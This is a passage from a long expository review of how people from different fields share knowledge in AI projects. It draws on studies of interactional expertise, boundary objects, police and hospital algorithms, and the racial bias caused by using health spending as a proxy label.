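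In reply, Collins and Evans agree that being close to the work helps people learn, but deny that it is necessary. Visitors to a detector mostly see concrete covers, steel tubes and screens they cannot interpret. Collins says he gained more from the conversations his visits made possible. He and Evans also point to the blind participants, who could not have watched a tennis match as adults. This fairly answers the claim that no examples exist, but it rests on one unusual group and an everyday subject, so it does not show that anyone could learn radiology or neural networks in the same way.

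An AI project can use the theory without settling this dispute, because the project has no reason to keep people away from the work. Both sides would expect a safety engineer to learn faster by sitting with the developers while they train a model than by meeting them once a month.

### Who does the explaining in AI projects

Three British research groups that applied AI to the care of people with several long-term illnesses had to do much of their learning in meetings. Henkin, Remfry and colleagues interviewed 13 members of these groups in early 2023 for *We'll have to see how it works*. Each group employed 20 to 30 researchers, many of them part-time, and many had never developed AI before.

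One data scientist described colleagues who showed clinicians fifteen slightly different ways of sorting patients into groups. Trying fifteen versions was interesting work to a computer scientist, but the clinicians wanted to know which one to use. A statistician on another project expected a single set of results from a plan fixed in advance. An epidemiologist missed having the measures of uncertainty that medical researchers take for granted. Explanation helped with some of these differences. A clinician without a machine learning background said colleagues explained their reasoning well enough to follow, even where the mathematics was still unclear.

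Much of the translation fell to coordinators, whose job was to involve patients and the public. One of them said that some researchers would simplify an explanation only so far, so the coordinator would look for a simpler one, sometimes on the internet. Henkin and colleagues found that researchers knew little about how much of this work the coordinators did. The coordinators could not solve every problem by explaining. Some patients wanted the research to address quality of life. Everyone could understand that request and still lack the data to meet it, because the medical records did not directly measure quality of life.

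The interviews show what people found difficult, but not whether they had understood correctly. The groups were also in their first full year, and Henkin and colleagues interviewed no patients.

A much longer study, *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), followed brokers whose explanations influenced decisions. It reports on 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, who used a learning algorithm to predict crime and asked a group of intelligence officers to explain its predictions to police managers. At first the officers passed predictions on as messengers. Later they interpreted them, and eventually they acted as curators who decided what the managers should receive. They had tried to learn how the algorithm reached its results and concluded that they never would. By the end they were replacing its predictions with their own judgement.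 An earlier paper on the same police force, *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman), likewise found that officers in a supporting role had gained increasing influence over police action.

The officers began by translating the algorithm's predictions, but when they replaced a prediction with their own, they were no longer translating. Their judgement may have been better, since they knew about policing and the algorithm had only its data. But managers who believed they were acting on the algorithm's output would have been wrong, and would have had no way to learn whether the algorithm worked.

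Collins's theory only partly explains this outcome. He could become fluent because physicists can tell one another why they expect a certain level of noise. Data scientists often cannot say why a complex model produced a particular prediction, so a newcomer cannot learn the reason by listening to them. More time with the developers might have taught the officers how the team had tested the algorithm and where it tended to go wrong. It probably would not have given them the reason managers wanted for sending a patrol to one street and not another. Authority also affected the outcome, because the managers understood the algorithm even less than the officers did and could not easily object when the officers began to choose for them.

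### Few bridges, and little time to build them

If fluency takes years, few people will have it, and contact between two fields may depend on those few. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for this pattern in published research, though they studied AI safety and AI ethics rather than machine learning and system safety. They use "AI safety" to mean work mainly on robustness, alignment and catastrophic risks, and "AI ethics" to mean work on present harms such as bias. Both groups publish at AI conferences.

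Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and linked authors who had written a paper together. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, using the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. The best-connected 1 percent, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0 percent of these chains.

Most of this apparent dependence on a few brokers has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics, because co-authorship networks usually contain a few prolific people who connect almost everyone. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the top 1 percent still accounted for 52.9 percent of the chains, only about five percentage points less than with the real labels. Better evidence of a divide is that chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 percent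 of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

Co-authorship is an imperfect sign of fluency. Someone may write papers with both groups because they supply a useful dataset, and someone who understands both may never publish with either. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method misses other kinds of intellectual exchange.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, one kind of work that crosses disciplines. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than those who worked on governance or the social side of AI. The technical researchers also favoured human studies over technical methods less strongly than the social researchers did.

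Lack of time was the biggest barrier to research with human participants, with an average score of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Career worries scored 0.9. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but had to drop it after losing a grant. Another said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some junior researchers said their supervisors discouraged or opposed work with human participants.

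Misunderstanding explains some of this, because several technical researchers knew little about qualitative methods such as long interviews. But a researcher who understood the value of such a study could still lack the money to run it. Most participants came through one conference that brings the two communities together, so the survey may understate how separate they are elsewhere.

### What the theory predicts for AI projects

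Collins and Evans did not write about safety engineers or ward alarms, so the three predictions here are inferences from their work.

When two groups have to reach a judgement together, they will do better if at least one person has spent a long time among the other group. For example, to decide whether more frequent nursing rounds would make up for the alarm's poor performance on patients with pacemakers, somebody has to see that extra rounds would change the model's inputs and that a night shift may be unable to do them. That person could be a nurse who has worked with developers for years or a developer who has spent years on wards. The groups don't need such a person to exchange a list of missed patients, because each side can check the list in its own way.

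The British interviews loosely fit this prediction, because the groups relied on clinicians and coordinators to connect the two sides. But they do not show that groups with more experienced go-betweens made better decisions. Projects that repeatedly made sound joint judgements without a go-between would count against the prediction, as would projects that had one and did no better than the rest. A project where nobody listened to the fluent person would be a different case, because the problem there would be authority.

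Reading or a short course often leaves people with more confidence than understanding. Collins warns that a clear account of a science makes readers feel that they understand it when they do not, and he wrote his challenge about Barish's argument to expose that feeling. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015) explain in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* that even careful readers are worse at judging which papers matter and which are out of date if they have never met the experts. Evans's failure to pass as a physicist fits this, as does Khlaaf's complaint that AI researchers borrowed hazard methods without knowing when each one applies.

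A project could test this with little effort by giving developers a two-day course on hazard analysis, then asking them to rate their own understanding and review a real analysis in which an experienced engineer had planted errors. The prediction is that their confidence would rise much more than the number of errors they found. If they found nearly as many as practising engineers, the prediction would be wrong, at least for that task. The test would also help distinguish a lack of skill from the effect of incentives. A developer who finds the errors in the exercise but approves a flawed analysis at work is probably under deadline pressure, which more training would not fix.

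Collins and Evans suggest that someone who can speak a field's language but not do its work will lose that fluency, or start to use the language wrongly, without regular conversation with people who do the work. They say this still needs testing, and none of the AI studies here followed brokers after they left a project. Practitioners can also fall behind. Collins and Evans mention Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, two scientists whose outdated expertise contributed to the South African government's decision not to give pregnant women antiretroviral drugs.

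The effect should be stronger in machine learning than in fields whose methods change more slowly. A safety engineer who worked with developers in 2022 and then moved to another department might still ask good questions about the models of that time. By 2026 the engineer might not know which of those questions still mattered, and colleagues who remembered the earlier work could keep trusting the engineer's answers.

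## How shared documents and diagrams work between groups

People fluent in both fields are scarce and sometimes leave, so groups also rely on boundary objects, which are shared forms, diagrams and other things that each group adapts to its own work. The idea comes from a study of a zoology museum.

### A museum that needed trappers

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She wanted a record of California's animals before farms and towns displaced them. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, describe how they got help from people with other goals. Amateur collectors loved nature and hoped to contribute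 to science, while many of the backwoods trappers wanted money. The university wanted prestige, and accepted a museum as long as Alexander paid for it.

Grinnell's theory required specimens with exact records of where and when they were caught. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label, a specimen is "just dead meat". Grinnell therefore wrote strict rules for collecting and labelling, which the trappers found a nuisance. Alexander complained that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

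Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success partly to these rules and partly to boundary objects, which they divide into four types. *Boundary Objects in Information Science* (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of each. A repository is an ordered collection, such as the museum's specimens. An ideal type is a simplified picture, such as a diagram or an atlas. A coincident boundary is a shared outline that each group fills with different contents, as everyone at the museum did with the state of California. A standardised form is a blank record that everyone fills in the same way.

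A specimen's label shows the three parts of the idea. First, people can interpret it flexibly. A trapper might see it as a condition of getting paid, while Grinnell saw it as data. Second, the groups' work shaped its form, since scientists could compare animals across decades only if every label gave a place and a date. Third, people moved between a loose shared version and tailored local ones. A skin labeled with a place and a date was enough for everybody, but Grinnell would have to sort such skins by habitat to test his theory. If the sorting revealed a gap, he could send collectors to fill it.

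Star and Griesemer acknowledge that the surviving archives contain much more about the director and the sponsor than about anyone else, so what the label meant to the trappers is partly guesswork.

### The part that most people remember

The term became popular. Huvila and colleagues report that other works had cited the 1989 article more than 6,300 times by April 2016, according to Google Scholar. Researchers have since described cancer, gender, metaphors, musical scores and water as boundary objects.

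A boundary object needs more than flexible interpretation. Different people nearly always see a thing differently, so almost anything would qualify on that basis alone. In a 2010 article, published in French as *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star complained that much of the literature concentrates on flexible interpretation and often confuses it with the movement between loose and tailored versions. She also thought the groups' circumstances deserved more attention. According to the online guide *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, her view was that these objects arise when groups with different interests have a specific piece of work to do together.

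Star's complaint matters for AI projects, where ambiguous words are common. When a hospital and a manufacturer use "validated" in different senses, the word is open to flexible interpretation. But nobody shaped it for their joint work or goes back and forth to compare the two senses, so it is not a boundary object on Star's full definition.

### Before the groups have settled who does what

Boundary objects suit groups that already know roughly how their work fits together. Charlotte Lee introduced the term "boundary negotiating artifact" for the documents and tools that people use to argue out meanings before they reach that point. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) summarises her five kinds: those people use to explain things to themselves, those for proposing new ideas, those for aligning knowledge, those for setting principles for the boundary between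 groups, and those borrowed from another group for unforeseen purposes. For the ward alarm, this might be a whiteboard sketch on which nurses and developers argue about what counts as deterioration. If they agree, their written definition could later become a boundary object.

Paul Carlile, who studies organisations, distinguished the kinds of difference that people have to overcome. His terms are syntactic, semantic and pragmatic, and they correspond to differences of vocabulary, of meaning and of interest. They are easiest to see on the ward:

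- Nurses write "obs" for the readings that the developers' database lists as "vitals". This is a difference of vocabulary, and a glossary would fix it.
- Both groups talk about "missed patients", but the developers count everyone who went to intensive care without a page, while the nurses leave out patients whom a doctor was already treating. This is a difference of meaning, and the groups would have to go through real cases to find it.
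- Adopting the nurses' definition would force the developers to retrain the model and delay a sale. This is a difference of interest, and it remains after everyone has understood everyone else.

Van Krimpen and van der Voort (2025) explain in *Co-creation with machine learning* that Carlile thought people have a stake in what they know. They lose something when they give up old knowledge, and learning something new also takes effort.

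### Repair records in aircraft support

*Achieving Safety* (Lutters and Ackerman, 2002) is a field study that shows what boundary objects do in a mature safety organisation. Lutters and Ackerman studied an office they call GTS-West, where an aircraft manufacturer's engineers tell airlines whether unusual repairs are acceptable. Wayne Lutters observed the office for thirteen months, followed twenty requests through the organisation, took notes on more than 210 parts of other cases and conducted over 80 interviews.

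The study concentrated on two groups. Structures, with 27 engineers, dealt with the airlines, and managers measured how quickly it answered them. Stress, with 32 engineers, calculated whether a repair would be strong enough. The company kept the Stress engineers away from the airlines so that they would not feel pressure to please a customer. For each request, the groups shared an electronic record of the problem, the analysis, the answer and any approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Stress used the record to build a case for or against the repair, and Structures used it to write instructions that a repair crew could follow.

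In one case, an airline found that a plate near the base of an aircraft's tail had eleven fasteners instead of the thirteen on the blueprint. Nadya, an engineer in Structures, guessed that someone had drilled the holes wrongly in the factory thirty years before. She searched the records and found one from 1982 that seemed to describe an identical problem, but it was short on detail and older than the FAA's current order about the part, so she could not rely on it.

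Samir, the Stress analyst, skipped the usual calculations and argued that the plate had lasted thirty years without failing. Lutters and Ackerman believe he was also relying on his confidence in this airline, whose mechanics would have found and reported any problem. Thirty years without a reported problem would be much weaker evidence at an airline with careless inspections.

Engineers constantly made such distinctions between airlines but often left them out of the records, because the records were an audit trail and might cause legal trouble. In another case, an analyst had a colleague talk a repair crew through some measurements because a written instruction would have implied that the crew couldn't do the job. Later readers would see the decision without part of the reason for it, so engineers had to reinterpret an old record each time they used it. Lutters and Ackerman suggest adding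 a brief note on the airline's condition at the time, since nobody could record the whole context.

The records also made the work look more orderly than it was. One analyst, in a hurry, left a note on a specialist's chair instead of formally reassigning the job. His supervisor later edited the record to look as if the analyst had followed the official procedure.

These engineers had to keep reinterpreting their records despite standard forms, long experience and several layers of checking, so newer fields should expect at least as much of this work. But the study covers one office, and Lutters and Ackerman warn that its culture was unusual.

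### Slides, sketches and raw data in AI teams

AI teams often lack a shared record as settled as the one at GTS-West. For *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) interviewed three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM over ten sessions. The four worked in a department that built models for other parts of the company and handed them over. In six of the sessions, they discussed documents they had used to explain their work.

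All four relied on PowerPoint slides. The consultant once spent two to three days on three slides about precision (the share of a model's alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it catches). The receiving team understood the terms better afterwards but still could not see what they meant for the business. The slides also described the model at a single moment, while the model kept changing. Piorkowski and colleagues didn't ask why people accepted these limitations. They suspect the reasons are that slides are familiar, flexible and easy for managers to pass on to other managers.

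A slide deck like this is a version made for one audience, and corrections to it may never reach anyone else. Some of the team's other documents made it easier to share answers and corrections. After two or three meetings, one data scientist noticed that the same questions kept coming up and put the answers in a shared document. The data scientists also wrote down what they had learned about the business from its data, and the business experts reviewed and corrected these notes.

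The same data scientist described turning the business experts' phrase "near match" into a calculated measure of closeness. Both sides could discuss near matches, but the data scientist doubted that the experts understood how the code combined the different elements. That might be fine in a progress meeting, but it would be a problem if an expert had to judge whether a particular match was sound.

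These findings come from four people at one company, all on the developers' side. Nobody asked the people who received the slides what they had understood.

Subramonyam and colleagues conducted a broader study, with 21 interviews at 14 organisations. They spoke to designers, who plan what users will see and do, as well as to engineers, data scientists and managers. Ordinary software teams save effort by hiding details from one another. For example, a designer describes how a screen should behave, and an engineer builds it from that description without needing to know about the research on users. Programmers call such a simplified description an abstraction.

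This arrangement often worked badly for AI products. In one company, AI developers created a set of labels for media content and asked a designer to fit them into a voice assistant. The labels meant little to users, and the designer had to ask for changes. An engineer elsewhere thought a detailed design document was "garbage" because it did not suit how the software would have to work.

Teams got around the problem by sharing makeshift documents and prototypes that showed details they would normally hide. Subramonyam and colleagues call these "leaky abstractions". Designers shared storyboards and raw data about users, while engineers shared spreadsheets of a model's raw output. In one project, a designer wanted a model to recognise ten facial expressions. The engineers built a rough version and found that it worked poorly on three of them but well on two that were not on the list. The designer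 could then revise the list before anyone built the finished product.

The right amount of detail depended on the reader. A team working on a medical product first showed users a probability as a number and later as "high", "medium" or "low". Users preferred the categories, but anyone who had to check the boundaries between them would still need the numbers.

Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish leaky abstractions from Lee's boundary negotiating artifacts. In their view, Lee's artifacts help people decide where a boundary should be, while leaky abstractions let people break through an existing boundary to solve a particular problem. The difference may be small in practice, since a team that keeps breaking through a boundary is probably also changing it.

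Practitioners faced other difficulties besides misunderstanding. AI researchers had incentives to explore new capabilities whether or not users needed them, and one group of designers had to invite themselves to the sessions where experts labelled the training data. The interviewees came through alumni networks, industry contacts and referrals, and they judged their own success. The study therefore shows what practitioners believe helped them, but it did not compare the products they made.

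People can adapt even a simple shared analogy to their own concerns and bring it back to the discussion. *Machine Learning Explanations as Boundary Objects* (Ayobi, Stawarz and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop where AI researchers explained a kind of learning from rewards to people with type 1 diabetes by comparing it to training a dog with cookies. One participant reused the comparison to argue that users should be able to stop a system from learning a false pattern. Another pointed out that cookies are not a reward for people with diabetes. The study did not test how well anyone had understood the method, but both remarks gave the researchers something they could use.

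### New gaps at a Dutch inspectorate

Direct cooperation can close one gap between groups but open another. At the Dutch Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate, data scientists and inspectors together built a model that scores online advertisements for fluorinated greenhouse gases. A high score means the seller may be breaking the rules. Inspectors and other future users labelled the advertisements that the developers used to train the model. Floris van Krimpen followed the work for twelve months, attending 25 hours of meetings and conducting 14 interviews with 15 people.

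The two groups agreed on a goal and came to feel they owned the project jointly. One inspector said they had really developed it together. But they still differed in vocabulary and meaning. The inspectors called the result a "tool", and one did not know what its makers called it. A data scientist said data science was like magic to many inspectors, and an inspector said the data scientists had no idea what an inspection looked like.

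Carlile's account suggests a different order, because he held that people need a common vocabulary and common meanings before they can deal with differences of interest. Here the interests seemed to come together while differences in vocabulary and meaning remained. But van Krimpen and van der Voort point out that the programme set out to unite people around a goal and attracted inspectors who were already keen on new technology. Their interests may never have been far apart. It is safer to conclude that people can want the same result and still misunderstand each other about it.

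Meanwhile, a gap opened between the inspectors on the project and their colleagues outside it. Van Krimpen and van der Voort call this a waterbed effect, because pressing down on a waterbed in one place makes it rise in another. Some inspectors had expected the model to solve their problem or to reveal companies they had never heard of, and it did neither. Brokers had a similar effect in the Dutch police, but at the inspectorate the developers and users worked together directly. Part of the gap may predate the project, since enthusiasts had probably already differed from their colleagues.

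Some obstacles would have remained even with better explanations. Innovation was part of the data scientists' job, but the inspectors had inspections to carry out and were often judged by the organisation on other measures.

### One line of documentation and three readers

The documentation for the ward alarm might contain this line: "If there is no new blood test, the model uses the most recent result on file." A safety engineer, a nurse and an auditor checking the hospital's records for a regulator can all accept this as true, but they need different things from it.

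| Reader | Question | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How old can a result get before the alarm might miss a patient? | An entry in the hazard analysis that sets a limit of 24 hours and requires a warning after that |
| Nurse | Can I rely on a silent pager for this patient tonight? | The time of the last blood test on the ward screen, with an instruction to check the patient if the warning appears |
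| Auditor | Did the manufacturer and the hospital keep to the limit? | The evidence for the limit, the name of the person who approved it and a log of every warning |

The nurse working at three in the morning needs the short note on the screen because a document containing all of this would take too long to read, but the auditor needs more detail than the note gives. Piorkowski and colleagues likewise argue that documentation should suit each reader's role and that most existing methods are too static to do this.

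But separate versions can diverge. Suppose the hospital stops doing routine blood tests on Sundays. By Sunday evening the warning is showing for half the ward, and the nurses begin to ignore it. If one of them reports this, the engineer can look for a better control, the developers can update the documentation and the auditor can see why the limit changed. Otherwise, the original line is still true and the log is still complete, but the warning no longer protects anyone.

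### When a shared document should help

The following predictions are inferences from this research. Star, Carlile and the others did not make them about AI.

A shared document should help for as long as people keep moving between it and their local versions. The facial expressions and corrected notes at IBM fit this prediction, as does the constant reinterpretation at GTS-West. But people who keep revising a document also keep talking to each other, and the benefit might come entirely from the talking. A test could compare teams that meet equally often and count how many local corrections reach the shared document. The prediction would be wrong if the model or the wards had changed and teams with few corrections still made no more mistakes than the others.

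A form should be able to fix what everyone records without doing harm, provided that each group can still adapt the result to its own work. The museum seems to be an example, since Grinnell's rules were strict and standardised forms were one of its four types of boundary object. A form should do harm when it becomes the only version that people may use, because a nurse, for example, then has nowhere to write that the night shift ignores the Sunday warning. In a passage that the blogger Samuel Moore quotes, Star observed that administrators and regulators often try to make the loose and the tailored versions equivalent.

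Huvila and colleagues report that Star expected standard systems to produce leftover categories, such as "none of the above", and people to create new objects to handle whatever ended up there. A hospital could check for this by counting the important facts entered under "other" and the private spreadsheets staff keep. If staff used a fixed form for years with few such additions and no rise in errors, that would be evidence against Star's prediction. If nurses stopped writing comments because managers never acted on them, the cause would be how managers used their authority, not the form.

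Regulators may still prefer a fixed form because it lets them compare many products. The same tension should affect safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and tools for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision.

Finally, a document cannot by itself settle a conflict between groups' interests. Not all differences are conflicts. Grinnell wanted data and the trappers wanted money, and Alexander could satisfy both by paying. GTS-West had a harder case when a foreign airline found a major crack in the same kind of plate that Samir had examined, and asked to fly another 1,000 hours before replacing it. Samir considered this unacceptable, but he had no authority to ground a foreign aircraft, and a clearer record would not have given him any. He designed a temporary repair valid for six months, and predicted that the airline would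 not order the new part until the six months were over. Similarly, an engineer told Subramonyam and colleagues that customers had labelled data poorly. The engineer suspected that the work did not serve the customers' goals, and perhaps that they feared automation.

Carlile's work gives documents a larger role when interests differ. According to Huvila and colleagues, he matched differences of interest with objects such as models and maps, which can help people transform what they know. A draft staffing plan, for example, might show managers and nurses that Sunday blood tests would be less of a burden than either group had feared. The plan would then have corrected a partial misjudgement of their own interests. Real counterevidence would be a case in which two sides with opposed interests changed course because of a document alone, while money, time and authority stayed the same. To recognise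 such a case, an observer would have to record what each side stood to lose, and do so before anyone read the document. Otherwise, any conflict that a document resolved could be explained away as a misunderstanding.

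## How a piece of work becomes a prediction task

Before anyone can document a model, a team has to decide what it will predict. A computer cannot learn from a goal like "get help to patients who are getting worse", so the team has to choose a measurable stand-in, find a record of it in thousands of past cases to use as the label, and decide whose account of the work to trust. Each choice is a translation that can leave out something the people doing the work rely on.

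The developers of the ward alarm used the need for intensive care as a stand-in for getting worse, and "moved to intensive care within twelve hours" as the label. When the intensive care unit is full, a patient who needs a bed there stays on the ward and is labelled "no". The label is also "no" for a patient who dies before the move or has asked not to be moved. So the model learns to predict partly who gets worse and partly who gets a bed. A night nurse could quickly explain this, but the developers would have to ask. Teams that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, also have to choose between competing definitions of the illness.

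### From a good customer to a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows a chain of such choices at a large US e-commerce company, where one of the researchers worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its project manager hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

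Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer could finance the person. But few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. The business analysts then contributed a rule of thumb that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances of a loan, and the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

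The project started out matching people to dealers but ended up sorting people into two groups. It no longer accounted for a dealer willing to lend to someone with a score of 480. The new task was also very hard, because many people had scores around 500, and the models did little better than chance in that range. The project stopped two months later.

Better explanation would probably not have saved the project. The staff knew what they were giving up at each step, but dealers had little reason to share their decisions, and the company could not legally obtain exact credit scores without each person's consent. The stand-in did change how people talked about the problem, though. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he described the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another and did not mention how hard it was to define a good lead.

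More recent interviews suggest why stand-ins drift like this. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education in late 2023. Most still relied on data that someone else had collected for another purpose. They were often strict about accuracy but flexible about validity, which is whether a label measures what it should. One used a fixed accuracy score to decide whether to go ahead with a project. Another wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart problems too hard to predict and switched to kidney problems. The switch was controversial because the model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new label. The data scientist accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a tool for a clinic.

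Some of these problems do not show up in a model's accuracy. One data scientist in the study had a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests well. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the team planned to use the model on everyone who came to a general clinic. The data scientist noticed the mismatch by asking how the records had been produced. The team could not find a way round it and dropped the project.

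These are the data scientists' own accounts, and Guerdan and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, so other teams may be less careful.

### Scheduling operations at a Canadian hospital

The choice of whom to consult is easiest to examine when researchers have watched both the design meetings and the work itself. Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025), in *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, observed both at a Canadian hospital that was developing a tool to schedule operating rooms. The tool would predict how long each operation would take, warn of likely overruns and apply rules for prioritizing patients. The researchers attended 23 meetings, shadowed the scheduling clerks for 82 hours, conducted 36 formal and 20 informal interviews, and read 478 pages of design documents.

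Surgeons and the project's sponsors described scheduling to the developers as a process in which surgeons set the priorities and clerks carried them out. "They just fill the slots," one surgeon said. "We've already made the decisions." The design therefore treated a patient's anxiety, readiness or disrupted life as noise. The clerks and nurses who actually produced the schedule took no part in development.

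Bhardwaj and Faraj saw the clerks do much more than fill slots. The clerks used a surgeon's shorthand, recent cancellations and other staff's notes to work out whether a patient was really ready. They knew which surgeons booked too many operations and which finished early. When an emergency arrived or equipment broke, they rearranged the day.

The tool's rule for "previously cancelled" patients excluded some of the people it was supposed to help. The hospital treats major injuries, so emergencies often displace planned operations, and the rule was meant to give displaced patients priority. But the system counted only cancellations on the day of surgery, so a patient who heard the night before got no priority. One clerk recalled a man who "chartered a plane to come in and got canceled" but did not qualify.

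The rule used the date of the cancellation as a stand-in for the harm it did. A patient who lives across the street and hears at eight in the morning would move ahead of the man with the plane. Counting every cancellation in the previous week would include him, but also people who lost very little. The clerks considered things like long journeys and childcare when they rescheduled. A form could record some of that, so at least part of the problem looks easy to fix once somebody describes the case.

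That would make the absent expert the main cause, but the evidence does not quite settle it. Bhardwaj and Faraj do not say who chose the same-day limit or how the developers responded to cases like this one. If the sponsors heard about the plane and kept the limit because it was simple, their authority over the design was the cause.

#### Unreliable codes and durations

To predict how long an operation would take, the model had to learn from past operations. For each one, the hospital had the surgeon's code for the type of surgery and a recorded duration, but neither was reliable. Surgeons sometimes entered the code of a different operation to get the equipment they wanted, even though that operation was usually shorter. One clerk knew a surgeon who always put down two and a half hours for operations that took at least three and a half.

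Specialties also measured time differently, with some leaving out preparation and others leaving out anaesthesia. Suppose three operations each need 40 minutes of anaesthesia and two hours of surgery, and the specialty records only the surgery. A model trained on those records would predict six hours for all three, but the room would be busy for eight. A held-out test would not reveal the error, because the test records leave out the same 40 minutes.

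A surgeon who chose the wrong code to get certain equipment did so knowingly, and had little reason to mention the habit in a design meeting. The clerks had noticed it because they had to deal with the overruns, but they were not at the meetings. A team that wants to know whether its data are sound should therefore ask the people who have to deal with bad records as well as the people who create them.

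#### A conflict that the clerks had hidden

The meetings also revealed a disagreement about which patients should come first. Administrators wanted to reduce waiting times, which were a visible problem in the region. A nurse manager asked whether to prioritize a patient who had waited almost a year or "put the cancer first". Clerks had been settling such conflicts case by case, so other people hardly noticed them. A tool needs a rule in advance, and even if the developers understood both positions, they couldn't know what to build until somebody with authority chose that rule.

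Bhardwaj and Faraj call the result "epistemic foreclosure", meaning that early choices about what to represent shut out other kinds of knowledge too soon. The result also resembles a trading zone in which the dominant side's description replaces everyone else's. Bhardwaj and Faraj have strong evidence of what the design left out, but they cannot show that patients did worse, because the tool was still in development.

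The study is plainly sympathetic to the clerks and gives too little attention to the surgeons' side. The project aimed at consistency and transparency, and a fixed rule is easier to inspect than a clerk's judgement. A clerk might unintentionally favour patients who argue well on the telephone. The study did not measure whether the clerks' decisions were fair. A hospital could compare the clerks with the tool by having both schedule the same past weeks, then asking reviewers who do not know which schedule is which to judge how each treats patients.

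Rogers, Toscos and Guha describe a related tool that helps orthopaedic surgery staff decide where an operation should take place. They too found that such decisions depend on fragmented documents and unwritten local knowledge. Their tool uses explicit rules and keeps a person involved in the decision. Explicit rules have the advantage that staff can read them and object. But the same-day limit was also an explicit rule, and making a rule explicit helps only if someone shows it to the clerks.

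### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

A tool already in use provides much better evidence of how a label can affect patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose which patients got help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

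Ideally, the algorithm would have found the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Benefit is hard to predict, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most. The developers then measured need by spending. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified automatically. The system prompted doctors to consider the programme for other patients above the 55th percentile.

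Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

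Both results can be true because the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by them. Someone who cannot get to a clinic costs little, so a model that predicts spending rates them as healthy. Making the model more accurate at predicting spending would not help, because the gap in spending is real.

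Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of this choice in several ways, including a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the qualifying group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation shows the size of the gap, but no hospital could select patients this way without using race.

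They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

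Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. That group then accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness, so a buyer who mainly wanted to find expensive patients would have had reason to prefer the cost label.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent. People who review a model's output may fail to undo a choice made before training.

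#### Why nobody had changed the label

The manufacturer's response suggests that misunderstanding was a large part of the cause. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it, the company repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two groups then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, and they planned to build on this in a later version.

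But the manufacturer's mistake was an ordinary one. An actuaries' society had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a company that did well on that test had little reason to look further. Reducing costs was also one of the programme's aims. Yet researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Either nobody who knew this helped to choose the label, or nobody acted on it.

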